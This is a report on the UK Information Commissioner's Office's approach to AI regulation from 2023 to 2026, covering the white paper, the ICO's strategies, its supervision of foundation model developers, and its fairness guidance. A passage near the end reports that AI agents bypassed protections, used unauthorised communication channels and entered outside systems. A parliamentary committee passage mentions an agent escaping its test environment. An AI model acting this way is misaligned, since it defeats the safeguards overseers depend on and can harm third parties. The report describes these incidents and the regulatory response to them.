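# The ICO's approach to AI under John Edwards and the UK white paper

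## The white paper's plan for AI and the ICO's place in it

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. It enforces the law on how organisations collect and use information about people, and it oversees the public's right to request information from public bodies. In 2023 the UK government decided to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through existing regulators, without a new law. Much of the work fell to the ICO because so many AI systems use information about people. John Edwards, previously New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, led the ICO from January 2022 to June 2026.

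Personal data is any information about a living person who could be identified from it, alone or combined with other information. Names, records of someone's movements and photographs of faces can all be personal data. Processing means almost anything an organisation does with such data, including storing and deleting it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it has most of the legal duties. Those duties come mainly from the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. It applies together with the Data Protection Act 2018. Under these laws the ICO can demand information, audit an organisation, order it to stop processing, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

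For most of the period the ICO was a "corporation sole". According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), this meant that the law vested every statutory power and responsibility in one person, the Commissioner. Edwards resigned on 19 June 2026 in connection with a workplace investigation. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission (still "ICO" below), took over with the same role and powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its executive and non-executive members decide collectively. It started with Paul Arnold as interim chief executive, seven new non-executive members and no permanent chair.

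### Five principles and no statute

In March 2023 the government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a policy document that usually comes before a bill). Ministers did not plan a bill, at least to begin with. They wanted each existing regulator to deal with AI inside its own field, using the laws it already enforced, and to steer by five principles:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and resist attack, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
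- Transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation uses AI and be able to learn, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair outcomes in markets.
- Accountability and governance: someone identifiable should answer for what a system does.
- Contestability and redress: people whom a harmful AI decision affects should have a way to challenge it.

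When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, the Financial Conduct Authority regulates the lending, the ICO regulates the use of applicants' data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination. Each would interpret "fairness" under its own statute. The white paper gave them no new powers. Ignoring one of its principles was not in itself illegal, so a regulator could act only if the same conduct also broke a rule it already enforced.

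To hold this approach together, the white paper proposed a central government team and a possible later law. The team would watch for risks across sectors, help the regulators to coordinate and look for gaps between them. After a trial period, ministers expected to place regulators under a statutory duty to "have due regard" to the principles. Such a duty is fairly weak. A public body must weigh something properly before it decides, and a court can intervene if it plainly failed to, but the body may still conclude that other considerations matter more. The duty would also have bound only the regulators, not companies.

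### What the ICO told ministers

The ICO replied in April 2023 with *The Information Commissioner's response to the Government's AI White Paper*. Its tone was friendly, and it agreed that AI governance should depend on context and risk, but most of the detail concerned places where the plan conflicted with an existing law.

The ICO began by pointing out that it regulates the use of personal data to design, train, test or run an AI system. This matters because a regime built around the uses of AI could easily have left its development unregulated. If a company gathers photographs of identifiable people to train a face recognition model, data protection law applies before the company has any customers. The ICO had already published guidance on AI and data protection, and had produced further guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for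 data science and AI. It audited organisations that used AI, had investigated the face recognition company Clearview AI jointly with its Australian counterpart, and chaired a working group on AI of 27 UK regulatory authorities.

The ICO acknowledged that its remit is limited, because some AI systems process no personal data. A faulty warehouse robot, or a model that helps someone design a weapon, can do great harm while raising few data protection questions.

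The white paper suggested joint guidance for businesses, with the new central function convening the regulators. The ICO welcomed the convening role but said that regulators themselves must produce the guidance on the laws they oversee, independently of government. It argued that businesses follow guidance to lower their risk of enforcement, and that only the regulator that enforces a law can assure them that it will. Small firms without in-house lawyers need that assurance most. The ICO also doubted that joint guidance on each principle would help much, since developers would still have to work out what "fairness" or "accountability" required in their own case. It thought guidance for a particular sector or use would probably serve them better, and suggested that ministers find out what developers wanted before commissioning anything. For coordination, it pointed ministers to the Digital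 Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which it already worked with three other regulators.

The ICO observed that the principles "map closely" to those in data protection law, which is largely right. The UK GDPR already requires security, transparency, fairness and accountability from anyone who processes personal data, and it gives people rights to object and complain. But fairness in data protection is a legal duty to use personal data in ways people would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm to them. If the white paper's "fairness" had come to mean something else, a company could have faced two tests under the same name, only one of them enforceable. So the ICO asked for the principles to be interpreted consistently with data protection law. In practice, existing law would then determine what the principles meant wherever personal data was involved, which covers a substantial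 portion of AI systems.

The ICO also proposed that the fairness principle cover how developers design and build AI systems, as well as how others use them. It read the draft as leaving out the development stage. A hiring model trained on a firm's past appointments, for example, can absorb any bias that shaped them, and someone else may have chosen that training data years before an employer starts using the model.

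The sharpest correction concerned automated decisions. Ministers had written that where an AI system contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, regulators should *consider* whether to require the operator to justify the decision to that person. A refusal of credit is a typical example. But Article 22 of the UK GDPR, as it then stood, already restricted decisions of this kind when a system made them without meaningful human involvement. Where it applied, the ICO wrote, being able to give a justification was "a requirement", and no regulator had any discretion to exercise. A business that relied on the white paper's wording could have broken the law while believing that it was following government policy. (A bill to amend Article 22 was already before Parliament, as the ICO noted. That bill failed, but the 2025 Act has since changed the rule.)

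Responsibility for redress was similarly unclear. The white paper gave regulators the task of clarifying how people could contest AI outcomes. The ICO replied that organisations normally have to do this because they control the systems, and asked whether its own role was instead to make people aware of their rights.

The response also covered the joint "sandbox" that ministers had proposed, a scheme in which regulators advise firms on new products before or during launch. The ICO drew on its experience of running its own sandbox to recommend opening the scheme to all digital innovation, because firms' questions are rarely only about AI. It also recommended making the advice quick, because a slow, intensive testing programme would reach few firms and would mainly suit those that need formal permission before launch, such as makers of medical devices. The ICO asked for discussions on funding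 too. As a regulator of the whole economy, it would have to produce material for one sector after another and coordinate with each sector's own regulator, which would cost more than it was then spending.

### What ministers took up

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the government's response to the consultation in February 2024, under the same title as the white paper. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) accommodated several of the ICO's points. On funding, regulators would get £10 million between them to build up their AI skills. This was a modest sum, about £370,000 each if shared equally among the 27 authorities in the ICO's working group. The DRCF would run the advice service as a pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, which extended beyond AI, as the ICO had recommended.

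The division of labour on guidance came out close to what the ICO had wanted. DSIT wrote guidance for regulators on how to apply the principles, and cited the ICO's updated guidance for organisations as an example of a regulator already acting. It also asked several regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024, which led to the ICO's strategy document. The central function got under way, with a new team to assess risks across sectors and plans for a steering committee of officials and regulators. The ICO did not need ministers to agree on Article 22, because the law bound operators of AI systems regardless of what was in a policy paper.

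DSIT kept the regime voluntary and said the government would "legislate when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". The Conservative government lost office in July 2024 without introducing a bill to create the proposed duty.

By then the debate had turned to legislation on AI developers. DSIT had conceded in the same document that highly capable general-purpose models, which one company builds and thousands of others adapt, challenge a system that regulates AI use by use. It made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop them. The new Labour government took up that idea in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, promising to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. The trade journalist Luís Rijo (2026) pointed out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that no AI bill had appeared more than two years later.

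The ICO follows the five principles at ministers' request, but Parliament requires it to enforce data protection law. If the two ever conflicted, it would have to follow the law.

### The argument for an AI bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, published the fullest criticism of this arrangement, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, on 14 September 2026. It had taken more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions with regulators, technology companies and the minister for AI. The committee accepted that many laws may already apply to AI systems, but found the overall regime "patchy and confused". It said that many regulators are each responsible for some of the harms and no single body coordinates them, so gaps in coverage can leave people harmed by AI without redress.

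This finding is awkward because the regime's central function was supposed to provide coherence. One reason for the problem may be that a team of officials can convene independent regulators but cannot direct them.

The committee's other main complaint was that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot a fault. One of its examples was software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Data protection law covers part of that case. The worker has rights against the employer, who is the controller of the staff data, and if the developer trained the model on personal data, the ICO can investigate the training too. But the UK GDPR puts its duties on those who process personal data or decide how others process it. A firm that merely sells a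 finished product may do neither, and the law does not hold it responsible for selling a faulty one. The ICO was right in 2023 that its remit reaches every stage of AI development, but at each stage it covers only the use of personal data.

The bill the committee wants would sort AI systems by risk and put heavier obligations on the riskier ones. Rijo's account of its 20 formal recommendations includes:

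- bans on subliminal techniques, on software that infers people's emotions, and on very powerful systems capable of escaping human control;
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- checks that every company in the supply chain would have to carry out, according to its role;
- an obligation to tell people when an organisation is using AI and to explain what for.

A new regulator would enforce all this and have the power to take systems off the market. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' press notice *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement".

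A second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a related conclusion from a security perspective. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to stop a dangerous development. Hardly any of these are data protection matters. For instance, an organisation must report a serious personal data breach to the ICO, but it has no such duty if an AI agent escapes its test environment without touching anyone's data.

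There is still a case for relying on existing regulators. AI is a general-purpose technology, and a bad lending decision is a problem of lending law whether a person or a model made it. A new AI regulator would have to learn what the Financial Conduct Authority already knows about lending. Existing regulators can also act now, under statutes that the courts have partly interpreted. DSIT argued in 2024 that legislating before the risks were properly understood would sacrifice benefits and leave the country slow to adapt. It also listed Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of the approach, but this is weaker evidence because a stricter law would bind these companies. Nor would a new regulator remove the problem of overlap. If it had to approve a hiring system in advance, it would ask many of the questions about personal data and discrimination that the ICO already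 asks, and someone would have to decide which regulator prevailed when they disagreed.

The committee would keep the law flexible by putting only broad principles in the statute and leaving the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to revise. DSIT's own concession in 2024 makes it hard to argue for regulating general-purpose models use by use. The case for relying on existing regulators looks strongest for ordinary uses of AI in fields that already have a capable regulator, and much of the ICO's work involves such uses.

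### Principles first, then perhaps a bill

The government has not ruled out a bill. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of the business committee on 23 September that ministers were examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond, and were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The formal reply to the Joint Committee came on 20 November, six days after the two-month deadline. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the reply stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators.

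Ten days later the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, including Sobel. *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) shows how much the mood had changed since 2023. Burnham read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Business Quarter reported that when the committee asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation.

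The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four such principles: humans keep control of AI systems, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI is used for good ends and kept from bad actors. They are aimed at the companies building the most advanced models. Fairness and redress, which were two of the five principles in 2023 and are central to the ICO's work, have no direct counterpart among them. Even a fully successful international agreement based on these four principles could leave the Joint Committee's complaints about discrimination and remedies unresolved.

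Burnham hopes to settle the compact at a summit due in November 2027, more than four and a half years after the white paper, though he accepted that governments might have to begin on safeguards sooner. Business Quarter found no timetable for a domestic bill. Until such a law exists, a company that deploys AI in Britain is subject to data protection, equality and consumer law and to the rules of its own sector.

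## The April 2024 strategy and how it was carried out

On 15 February 2024 the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote to the ICO to ask what it was doing about AI. Other regulators received similar letters. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, ministers wanted to know how each regulator was acting on the white paper and developing its own strategy. Pinsent Masons' *ICO among UK regulators to set out strategic approach to AI* counts 13 regulators that published a strategy by the 30 April deadline. The ICO's strategy, *Regulating AI: The ICO's strategic approach*, was 22 pages long.

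The ICO maintained that little about regulating AI was new. Sidley's *ICO Publishes Its Strategic Approach to Regulating AI* quotes its statement that it had been "regulating this field for well over a decade", with a 2014 report on big data and machine learning as an example. The claim is fair for systems that profile people or score them for credit, but that experience is less useful for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses, because they barely existed in 2014.

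The ICO called AI's potential "undeniable" and gave examples from medicine to entertainment. The risks it listed corresponded closely to the white paper's principles: bias, decisions that nobody can explain, poor security, and a lack of accountability and redress. It expected AI to make known problems worse and create some new ones, because AI systems act with some autonomy, adapt, and operate at scale. It singled out foundation models, face recognition and other biometrics, AI that affects children, and high-risk uses in fields such as recruitment, healthcare, education and financial services.

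### Five principles, five existing duties

As in 2023, the ICO wrote that the white paper's principles "mirror to a large extent" those it already enforced. It noted the government's assurance that the principles would not replace or contradict regulators' own statutory definitions. This assurance settled, at least on paper, the ICO's earlier worry about two competing tests of fairness. The table pairs each principle with the nearest duty in the UK GDPR and adds something the duty does not cover.

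| White paper principle | Nearest duty in data protection law | Outside that duty |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Keep personal data secure and accurate | Physical danger, and faults that involve no personal data |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people how and why you use their data | AI systems that use no personal data |
| Fairness | Use data as people would reasonably expect, without unjustified harm to them | Unfair outcomes in markets |
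| Accountability and governance | Comply, and be able to demonstrate it | Firms that only sell a finished product |
| Contestability and redress | Respect people's rights to object, to correct their data and to challenge certain automated decisions | Harm from a system that holds no data about the person |

The match is loosest in the first row. The ICO can ask whether a hospital's diagnostic system leaks patient records, but whether it misses tumours is mainly a question for the medical devices regulator. *The UK ICO Publishes Its Strategy on AI Governance*, by the lawyers Simon, Levi and colleagues, called the ICO "potentially a de facto AI regulator" because data protection law applies from design through to use. That holds only where personal data is involved.

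### Advice first

Organisations use most of the tools in the strategy voluntarily. The ICO publishes guidance and a risk toolkit, answers innovators' questions, runs its regulatory sandbox, and works with business accelerators to mentor new firms. The AI projects it planned to support in 2024 included a system to prevent falls among elderly people, one to identify people at risk of domestic violence, and software that removes personal data from drone images.

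The ICO's audits were also largely consensual. According to Simon and colleagues, it chose organisations based on reported breaches, complaints and media coverage, and gave them practical advice on their use of AI. By April 2024 it was auditing providers of age estimation and of recruitment software. The strategy cited past enforcement cases, including Clearview AI and Serco Leisure, which the ICO had ordered to stop using biometrics to monitor its staff.

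The ICO described data protection law as "risk-based" and wrote that organisations had to mitigate and manage risks, but "not necessarily completely" remove them. Simon and colleagues concluded that the ICO was not seeking complete compliance from AI developers. This seems to go too far, because the UK GDPR makes many duties proportionate to risk, so a company with sensible safeguards may be complying fully even if some risk remains. But other parts of the law are not matters of degree. A company must have one of a short list of legal grounds, known as a lawful basis, for using personal data, and good safeguards do not make up for lacking one. This difference became important once the ICO began to examine how developers train foundation models.

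Simon and colleagues made a better point in noting that the strategy gave no specific answers to the questions that troubled privacy lawyers most, such as what lawful basis could cover training. The ICO left these to a five-part consultation on generative AI, which it had launched that January and which received more than 200 responses. The ICO's *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), published in December with the results, reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data. The ICO also refined its position on the lawful basis for training on data scraped from the web and on how developers should build people's data rights into their models.

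In the strategy, the ICO promised to consult by spring 2025 on updated guidance for AI and automated decisions. It tied that date to a data protection bill that later failed. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, a report on online advertising from 13 November 2026, still lists its AI and automated decision-making guidance as "forthcoming".

### From principles to growth

Ministers wrote again in December 2024. This time the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Business Secretary were interested in economic growth, and Edwards replied on 16 January 2025. *Information Commissioner's Open Letter To The UK Prime Minister* (Scali, 2025) lists his offers, which covered AI, cheaper compliance for small firms, online advertising and transfers of data abroad. On AI, he proposed "a single set of rules for those developing or using AI products" and wanted the government to legislate so that these rules could become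 a statutory code of practice. He argued that legal uncertainty was holding back investment in a technology that could add £47 billion a year to the economy.

He also offered to pursue an "experimentation regime". In the existing sandbox, a firm gets advice but must still comply with the law. Under the new regime, the ICO would exempt a business from specific requirements for a limited time, under supervision, so that it could test an idea. The ICO cannot do this alone. In a progress letter to ministers a year later, the ICO (2026) acknowledged that data protection rules did not currently permit such real-world testing. It told them that it had won funding for feasibility and design work and would present options for changing the law. It had also commissioned a citizens' jury to find out what the public would accept.

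The same letter put the ICO's value to British businesses at about £233 million over five years. The figure is the ICO's own estimate and covers all its work, so it is not much use for judging the ICO's approach to AI.

Between these exchanges the ICO produced a plan of its own. On 5 June 2025 Edwards launched an AI and biometrics strategy at an event in Parliament with the all-party group on AI. It had four aims for the following year:

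- write a statutory code of practice for organisations that develop or deploy AI;
- set clear expectations for automated decisions, starting with recruitment and public services;
- ensure that companies develop foundation models lawfully;
- ensure that police use face recognition fairly and proportionately.

These are easier to check than the 2024 aims, which described a general stance and a long list of activities. In his speech *John Edwards speaks at ICO's event with the AI APPG in Parliament*, Edwards (2025) tied them to the ICO's research on what people feared, such as being misidentified by face recognition or losing a job because of a faulty automated decision. He argued that "reckless applications" of new technologies, not the technologies themselves, threatened public trust. He also linked privacy to growth, arguing that it would help companies sell AI because people who trust an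 organisation are more willing to use its products and share their data.

Ministers went further in their next request. In a template letter to regulators dated 28 January, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked for a plan by May. The plan was to cover guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, approval processes that could handle products that change after approval, ways to make anonymised or synthetic data available, and sandboxes where they would help. Regulators would then have to report every year, with metrics, on how they had enabled innovation and growth.

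In February 2024 ministers asked regulators how they were applying five principles. Two years later they asked what regulators were doing to help companies adopt AI, in a letter that does not mention the principles. The letter still covers safety, but mainly as a way to give the public enough confidence to use the technology. Ministers also asked for an annual report, where in 2024 they had asked for a single document. A regulator that must show each year how much innovation it has enabled has some reason to prefer advice to enforcement, although ministers did not use the letter to tell regulators to stop enforcing.

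The ICO (2026) published its reply on 29 May, three weeks before Edwards resigned. Paul Arnold, then the ICO's chief executive, signed it. According to Ward's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's summary, the reply aimed for the public to understand and have meaningful control over how AI systems use their data, and for organisations to know what the law requires of them. The ICO therefore kept people's rights in a plan that ministers had requested to support innovation. Its commitments included the statutory code, guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision), a simpler sandbox, and a resource to help small firms and public bodies check AI tools before buying them.

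The ICO promised more detail in a new AI strategy "in the coming months". It had apparently still not published one by early December 2026, when the year that its June 2025 strategy was meant to cover had already ended.

### Eleven developers

The ICO's work on foundation models is the clearest test of the approach, because a few companies make choices that affect nearly everyone. In 2025, the ICO set up a programme to supervise the developers of these models. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO chose 11 companies by three criteria: the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the UK market, and their use of higher-risk training data.

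The ICO reported on ten of them on 8 October 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026), the ICO expects a company that trains models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully open about what it does, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that its safeguards materially reduce the risk.

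All ten companies had "made, or committed to make" changes, in the ICO's phrase, including clearer information about the use of people's data, better ways to exercise data rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Whether a change was made or only promised matters a great deal, but the public accounts make this clear for only two companies. Both examples come from Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*.

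Anthropic has made its change by updating the privacy policy for people who do not use its products. The policy now explains the distinct purposes for which the company processes personal data at each stage of a model's development. This matters because most people whose information is in training data never gave it to the developer. Someone who once posted on a public forum, for example, may have no account with Anthropic and no obvious reason to read its policies.

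Apple has promised to add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment. "Legitimate interests" is a lawful basis that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The assessment records how the company weighed them. A regulator can check little in an assessment that doesn't describe the safeguards, so these additions would be a real improvement once Apple makes them.

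The other eight are hard to judge, because Privacy Laws & Business lists them as companies that have made changes but the ICO's own wording is looser. Some had certainly acted earlier. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), from January, credits its work with changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, Meta and LinkedIn, including better transparency and security. It also reports that some organisations stopped processing data until they could meet their legal obligations, which is a stronger result than a rewritten privacy notice. The page claims benefits for an estimated 18 million people, but this is the number of AI users in the UK, many of whom may never use these products.

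The argument for this approach is that in two years it brought changes or promises from ten companies, by Stan's count, including one based in China. Formal action against each would probably have taken much longer. Companies may also disclose more to a regulator that is not preparing a case against them. But the changes the public can see concern documents more than training itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept its promises. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. Outsiders could monitor it too if the ICO published each company's commitments with dates.

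### The investigation of Grok

The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its review of xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. That investigation was still under way in October 2026. Poireault reports that it is actually two investigations, one into X.AI and one into X Internet Unlimited Company, which belongs to the social network X. The ICO is examining how they processed personal data in connection with Grok, and the chatbot's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos.

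Pictures of recognisable people are personal data, and using a chatbot to make a woman in a photograph appear undressed is hard to reconcile with the duty to use such data fairly. The ICO can therefore ask what safeguards the companies had in place, whether or not the images also break other laws.

In the October announcement the ICO warned that it would intervene where organisations "expose people to avoidable harm or proceed without adequate safeguards". The Grok case will test whether it does. Because of the pause, the supervision programme has so far produced no reported changes at the one company under formal investigation. It is reasonable not to negotiate improvements with a company while investigating it, but the ICO's questions about how xAI trains its models now have to wait until the dispute about what Grok produces is settled.

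### Where training and the law conflict

The ICO also admitted in October that current training practices "present technical challenges when it comes to complying with UK data protection ...", which complicates its account of the ten. It is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. In 2023 and 2024 it had stressed how much of AI the existing law already covered. It now accepted that developers of foundation models struggle to comply with that law.

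The hardest problem is special category data, which includes information about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The law prohibits an organisation from using this data unless it meets one of a list of conditions as well as having a lawful basis. The lawyer Alex Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that none of the conditions fits model development neatly. One is explicit consent, but a company that scrapes billions of web pages cannot ask everyone they mention. Another covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a post about someone's illness may have come from a relative.

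Filters remove some of this material but do not solve the problem, because a developer often cannot tell whether a scrape will capture sensitive data until it has done so. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, accepts this in draft guidelines and proposes a solution based on a court ruling about search engines. Incidental collection may fall outside the prohibition, case by case, if the developer did not intend it, could not easily have foreseen it, and takes steps to stop the data spreading. The processing must also resemble what a search engine does, which looks difficult to show because a search engine directs people to a page, while a model learns from the page and produces its own text.

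The ICO's report also takes a position on whether a finished model itself contains personal data, as DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) notes. If a model does, its developer may have to handle requests to erase someone's information from the model as well as from the training set, and a company that only hosts a copy could have duties of its own. The ICO observed that a growing number of reports show people extracting training data from models, which can include passwords and email signatures.

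The "risk-based" approach of 2024 offers little help with special category data. A developer can collect less of it, but processing the rest is still unlawful if no condition applies. The ICO could order companies to stop, which might take widely used products off the British market, or it could wait for Parliament to change the law. It has chosen to secure what improvements it can and ask the government for help with the rest. That is defensible, since a ban would fall on ten companies for a practice that is common across the industry. But the people whose medical details are in the training data gain little from it, and developers have little reason to hurry.

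### Enquiries about AI agents

Edwards said in his 2025 speech that agents were next, giving the example of a system that not only writes a shopping list but also places the order in an online shop, using the user's identity and payment details. The ICO published the promised report in January 2026. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* describes 68 pages on likely uses, data protection concerns and openings for innovation. The report's chapter *Innovation opportunities* invites firms to bring agents to the ICO's sandbox and says that agents "must never take actions that break the law".

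Within months, agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents was "not an excuse for poor compliance". Legally this must be right, because the duties fall on the controller and cannot pass to software. It is less clear what compliance involves when an organisation did not foresee what its agent would do. For example, an organisation cannot tell people in advance why it will use their data if it does not know which data its agent will collect.

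The ICO put such questions to developers, deployers and outside experts in a six-week call for evidence that closed on 20 November. It will use the answers in its guidance on agents and in the statutory code. It is also studying what the public thinks of chatbots that adapt to each user, including those used for companionship.

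## The guidance on fairness and the move to a statutory code

Until the statutory code appears, the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) is the fullest account of what the ICO expects of an AI system. The ICO updated it on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the white paper, because British companies had asked what fairness required of them and because it wanted to support the government's plan to make fairness one of the principles for AI. The update added a chapter on fairness and an annex, mainly for engineers, that covers the stages of an AI system from first idea to retirement.

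The ICO's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice. A company that ignores a recommendation faces no penalty if it complies with the law in another way. Most of the technical advice is recommended, not required. But the ICO's auditors use the same guidance, so a company that does not follow a recommendation should be ready to explain why.

### Fairness in law and fairness in statistics

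Fairness in data protection law covers both how an organisation uses people's data and what happens to them as a result. In the ICO's *How do we ensure fairness in AI?* (2023), fairness depends on the overall impact on people and whether the organisation can show that this impact is proportionate and justified. The organisation owes this duty to each person, so a system that treats one applicant unfairly breaks the law even if it treats nearly everyone else fairly.

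Algorithmic fairness is narrower than fairness in data protection law. It is a set of statistical measures for comparing how a system distributes results or errors between groups. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* gives the example of an employer that checks whether its software shortlists too many women relative to men. The check doesn't cover the terms of the job or whether the candidates suit it. The annex has a better example, in which a private company scans thousands of faces a day in a public place without safeguards. Even if the system recognised every ethnic group equally well, the scanning would be unlawful, because data protection law also governs whether the company should be processing the data at all.

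The ICO uses "bias" for a leaning in how a person, institution or system makes decisions, and "discrimination" for the harm that results. Unjust discrimination by an AI system that uses personal data always breaches the fairness requirement in data protection law. The Equality Act 2010 has separate tests, and complying with one law does not guarantee compliance with the other. A bank whose model gives women lower credit scores, for instance, may have a defence under equality law if using the model is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The data protection requirement also applies to people the Equality Act does not specifically protect. The ICO gives the example of car insurance, where a more accurate risk model can make cover too expensive for price-sensitive customers.

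### What the ICO asks at each stage

The annex's guidance starts before anyone collects data. An organisation should write down what it wants to predict and whether it can observe it. Nobody can measure "a good employee" directly, so a firm substitutes performance reviews or sales figures, which may be less accurate for some groups. The organisation should also consider what choices the system has, because a lender whose system can only approve or decline may overlook terms so harsh that a vulnerable borrower could never keep up with them. The ICO recommends consulting the people affected, or representatives such as trade unions, because they may notice a mistaken assumption while it is still easy to correct.

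Next, the organisation should choose its statistical measures and record its reasons. The ICO (2023) explains two measures with a loan example, but gets one wrong. Under "equality of opportunity", people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. The standard definition of "equalised odds" adds that people who would default must also have the same chance of a wrongful approval. The ICO instead says the stricter measure adds that people who would repay must have the same chance of a wrongful refusal. Equality of opportunity already guarantees this, because if 80% of them are approved in both groups, 20% are refused in both.

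During data collection, the main concern is what the data leaves out or distorts. A lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Recruiters' past prejudices can also distort hiring data, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help.

Developers building a model should look for proxies, which are features that stand in for a characteristic the model does not use openly. A credit model that gives higher scores for correct capital letters on the application form may penalise people with dyslexia. Developers should also consider what the system maximises. A system that places job adverts where they get the most clicks may show engineering jobs mainly to men because men clicked on them in the past, which preserves the pattern. Showing some adverts at random could break this pattern but would reduce clicks.

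Testing should break results down by group and subgroup. An overall error rate of 10% can hide a much higher rate for a minority, and separate tests for race and sex can miss how a system treats black women. A company that buys a model should ask the vendor for its test results or run its own tests. The ICO makes another technical error when it suggests that a diagnostic system might prioritise "precision" to avoid missing cases. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct. Recall is the measure that accounts for missed cases, so an engineer who followed the ICO's advice could make the system miss more of them.

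The ICO expects organisations to keep monitoring an AI system after launch, because populations change and people start using systems for new purposes. An organisation must give people a simple way to contest decisions they think are unfair. It should also record how often its staff override the system, set limits beyond which it will stop using the system, and plan how to erase or anonymise the data when it retires the system.

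### Using sensitive data to find bias

Deleting sex or religion from a dataset often fails to prevent discrimination because other data can act as proxies for them. If more women than men in an industry work part-time, a redundancy model that uses working hours may disadvantage women even if the dataset does not record sex. Deleting the information also makes discrimination harder to detect, since an employer cannot compare results by religion if it does not know anyone's religion.

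Testing may therefore require special category data, and none of the legal conditions for using such data is specifically about bias in AI. In the ICO's example, an employer relies on a condition for monitoring equality of opportunity when it asks a sample of applicants about their religion to find out whether its CV-scoring system under-rates applicants of particular religions. Testing by age is simpler, because age is a protected characteristic under the Equality Act but not special category data.

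That condition covers only monitoring. An employer might find that its model treats disabled applicants more fairly if it uses information about their disability, for example to allow for the effect on their work history. But using that information to decide about a particular applicant needs explicit consent or a different public interest condition. The law therefore makes this kind of bias easier to detect than to correct in the most direct way. The restriction has a good reason, since information about disability can also be used against people.

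### An illustration: one hiring tool, two groups

Developers can try to reduce bias by rebalancing the training data, changing how the model learns or adjusting its output afterwards. The ICO warns that improvements in training may not carry over to new data, that these techniques can conflict with discrimination law, and that some fairness measures are incompatible. An invented hiring tool illustrates the incompatibility. It screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In both groups, it passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones.

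| Illustration | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Suitable applicants passed | 400 | 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants passed | 50 | 75 |
| Total selected | 450 (45%) | 275 (27.5%) |
| Suitable share of those selected | 89% | 73% |

The tool satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same for both groups. It fails a test of equal selection rates by 17.5 percentage points. It also fails a test of whether selected applicants from each group are equally likely to be suitable, since those from group A are more likely to be.

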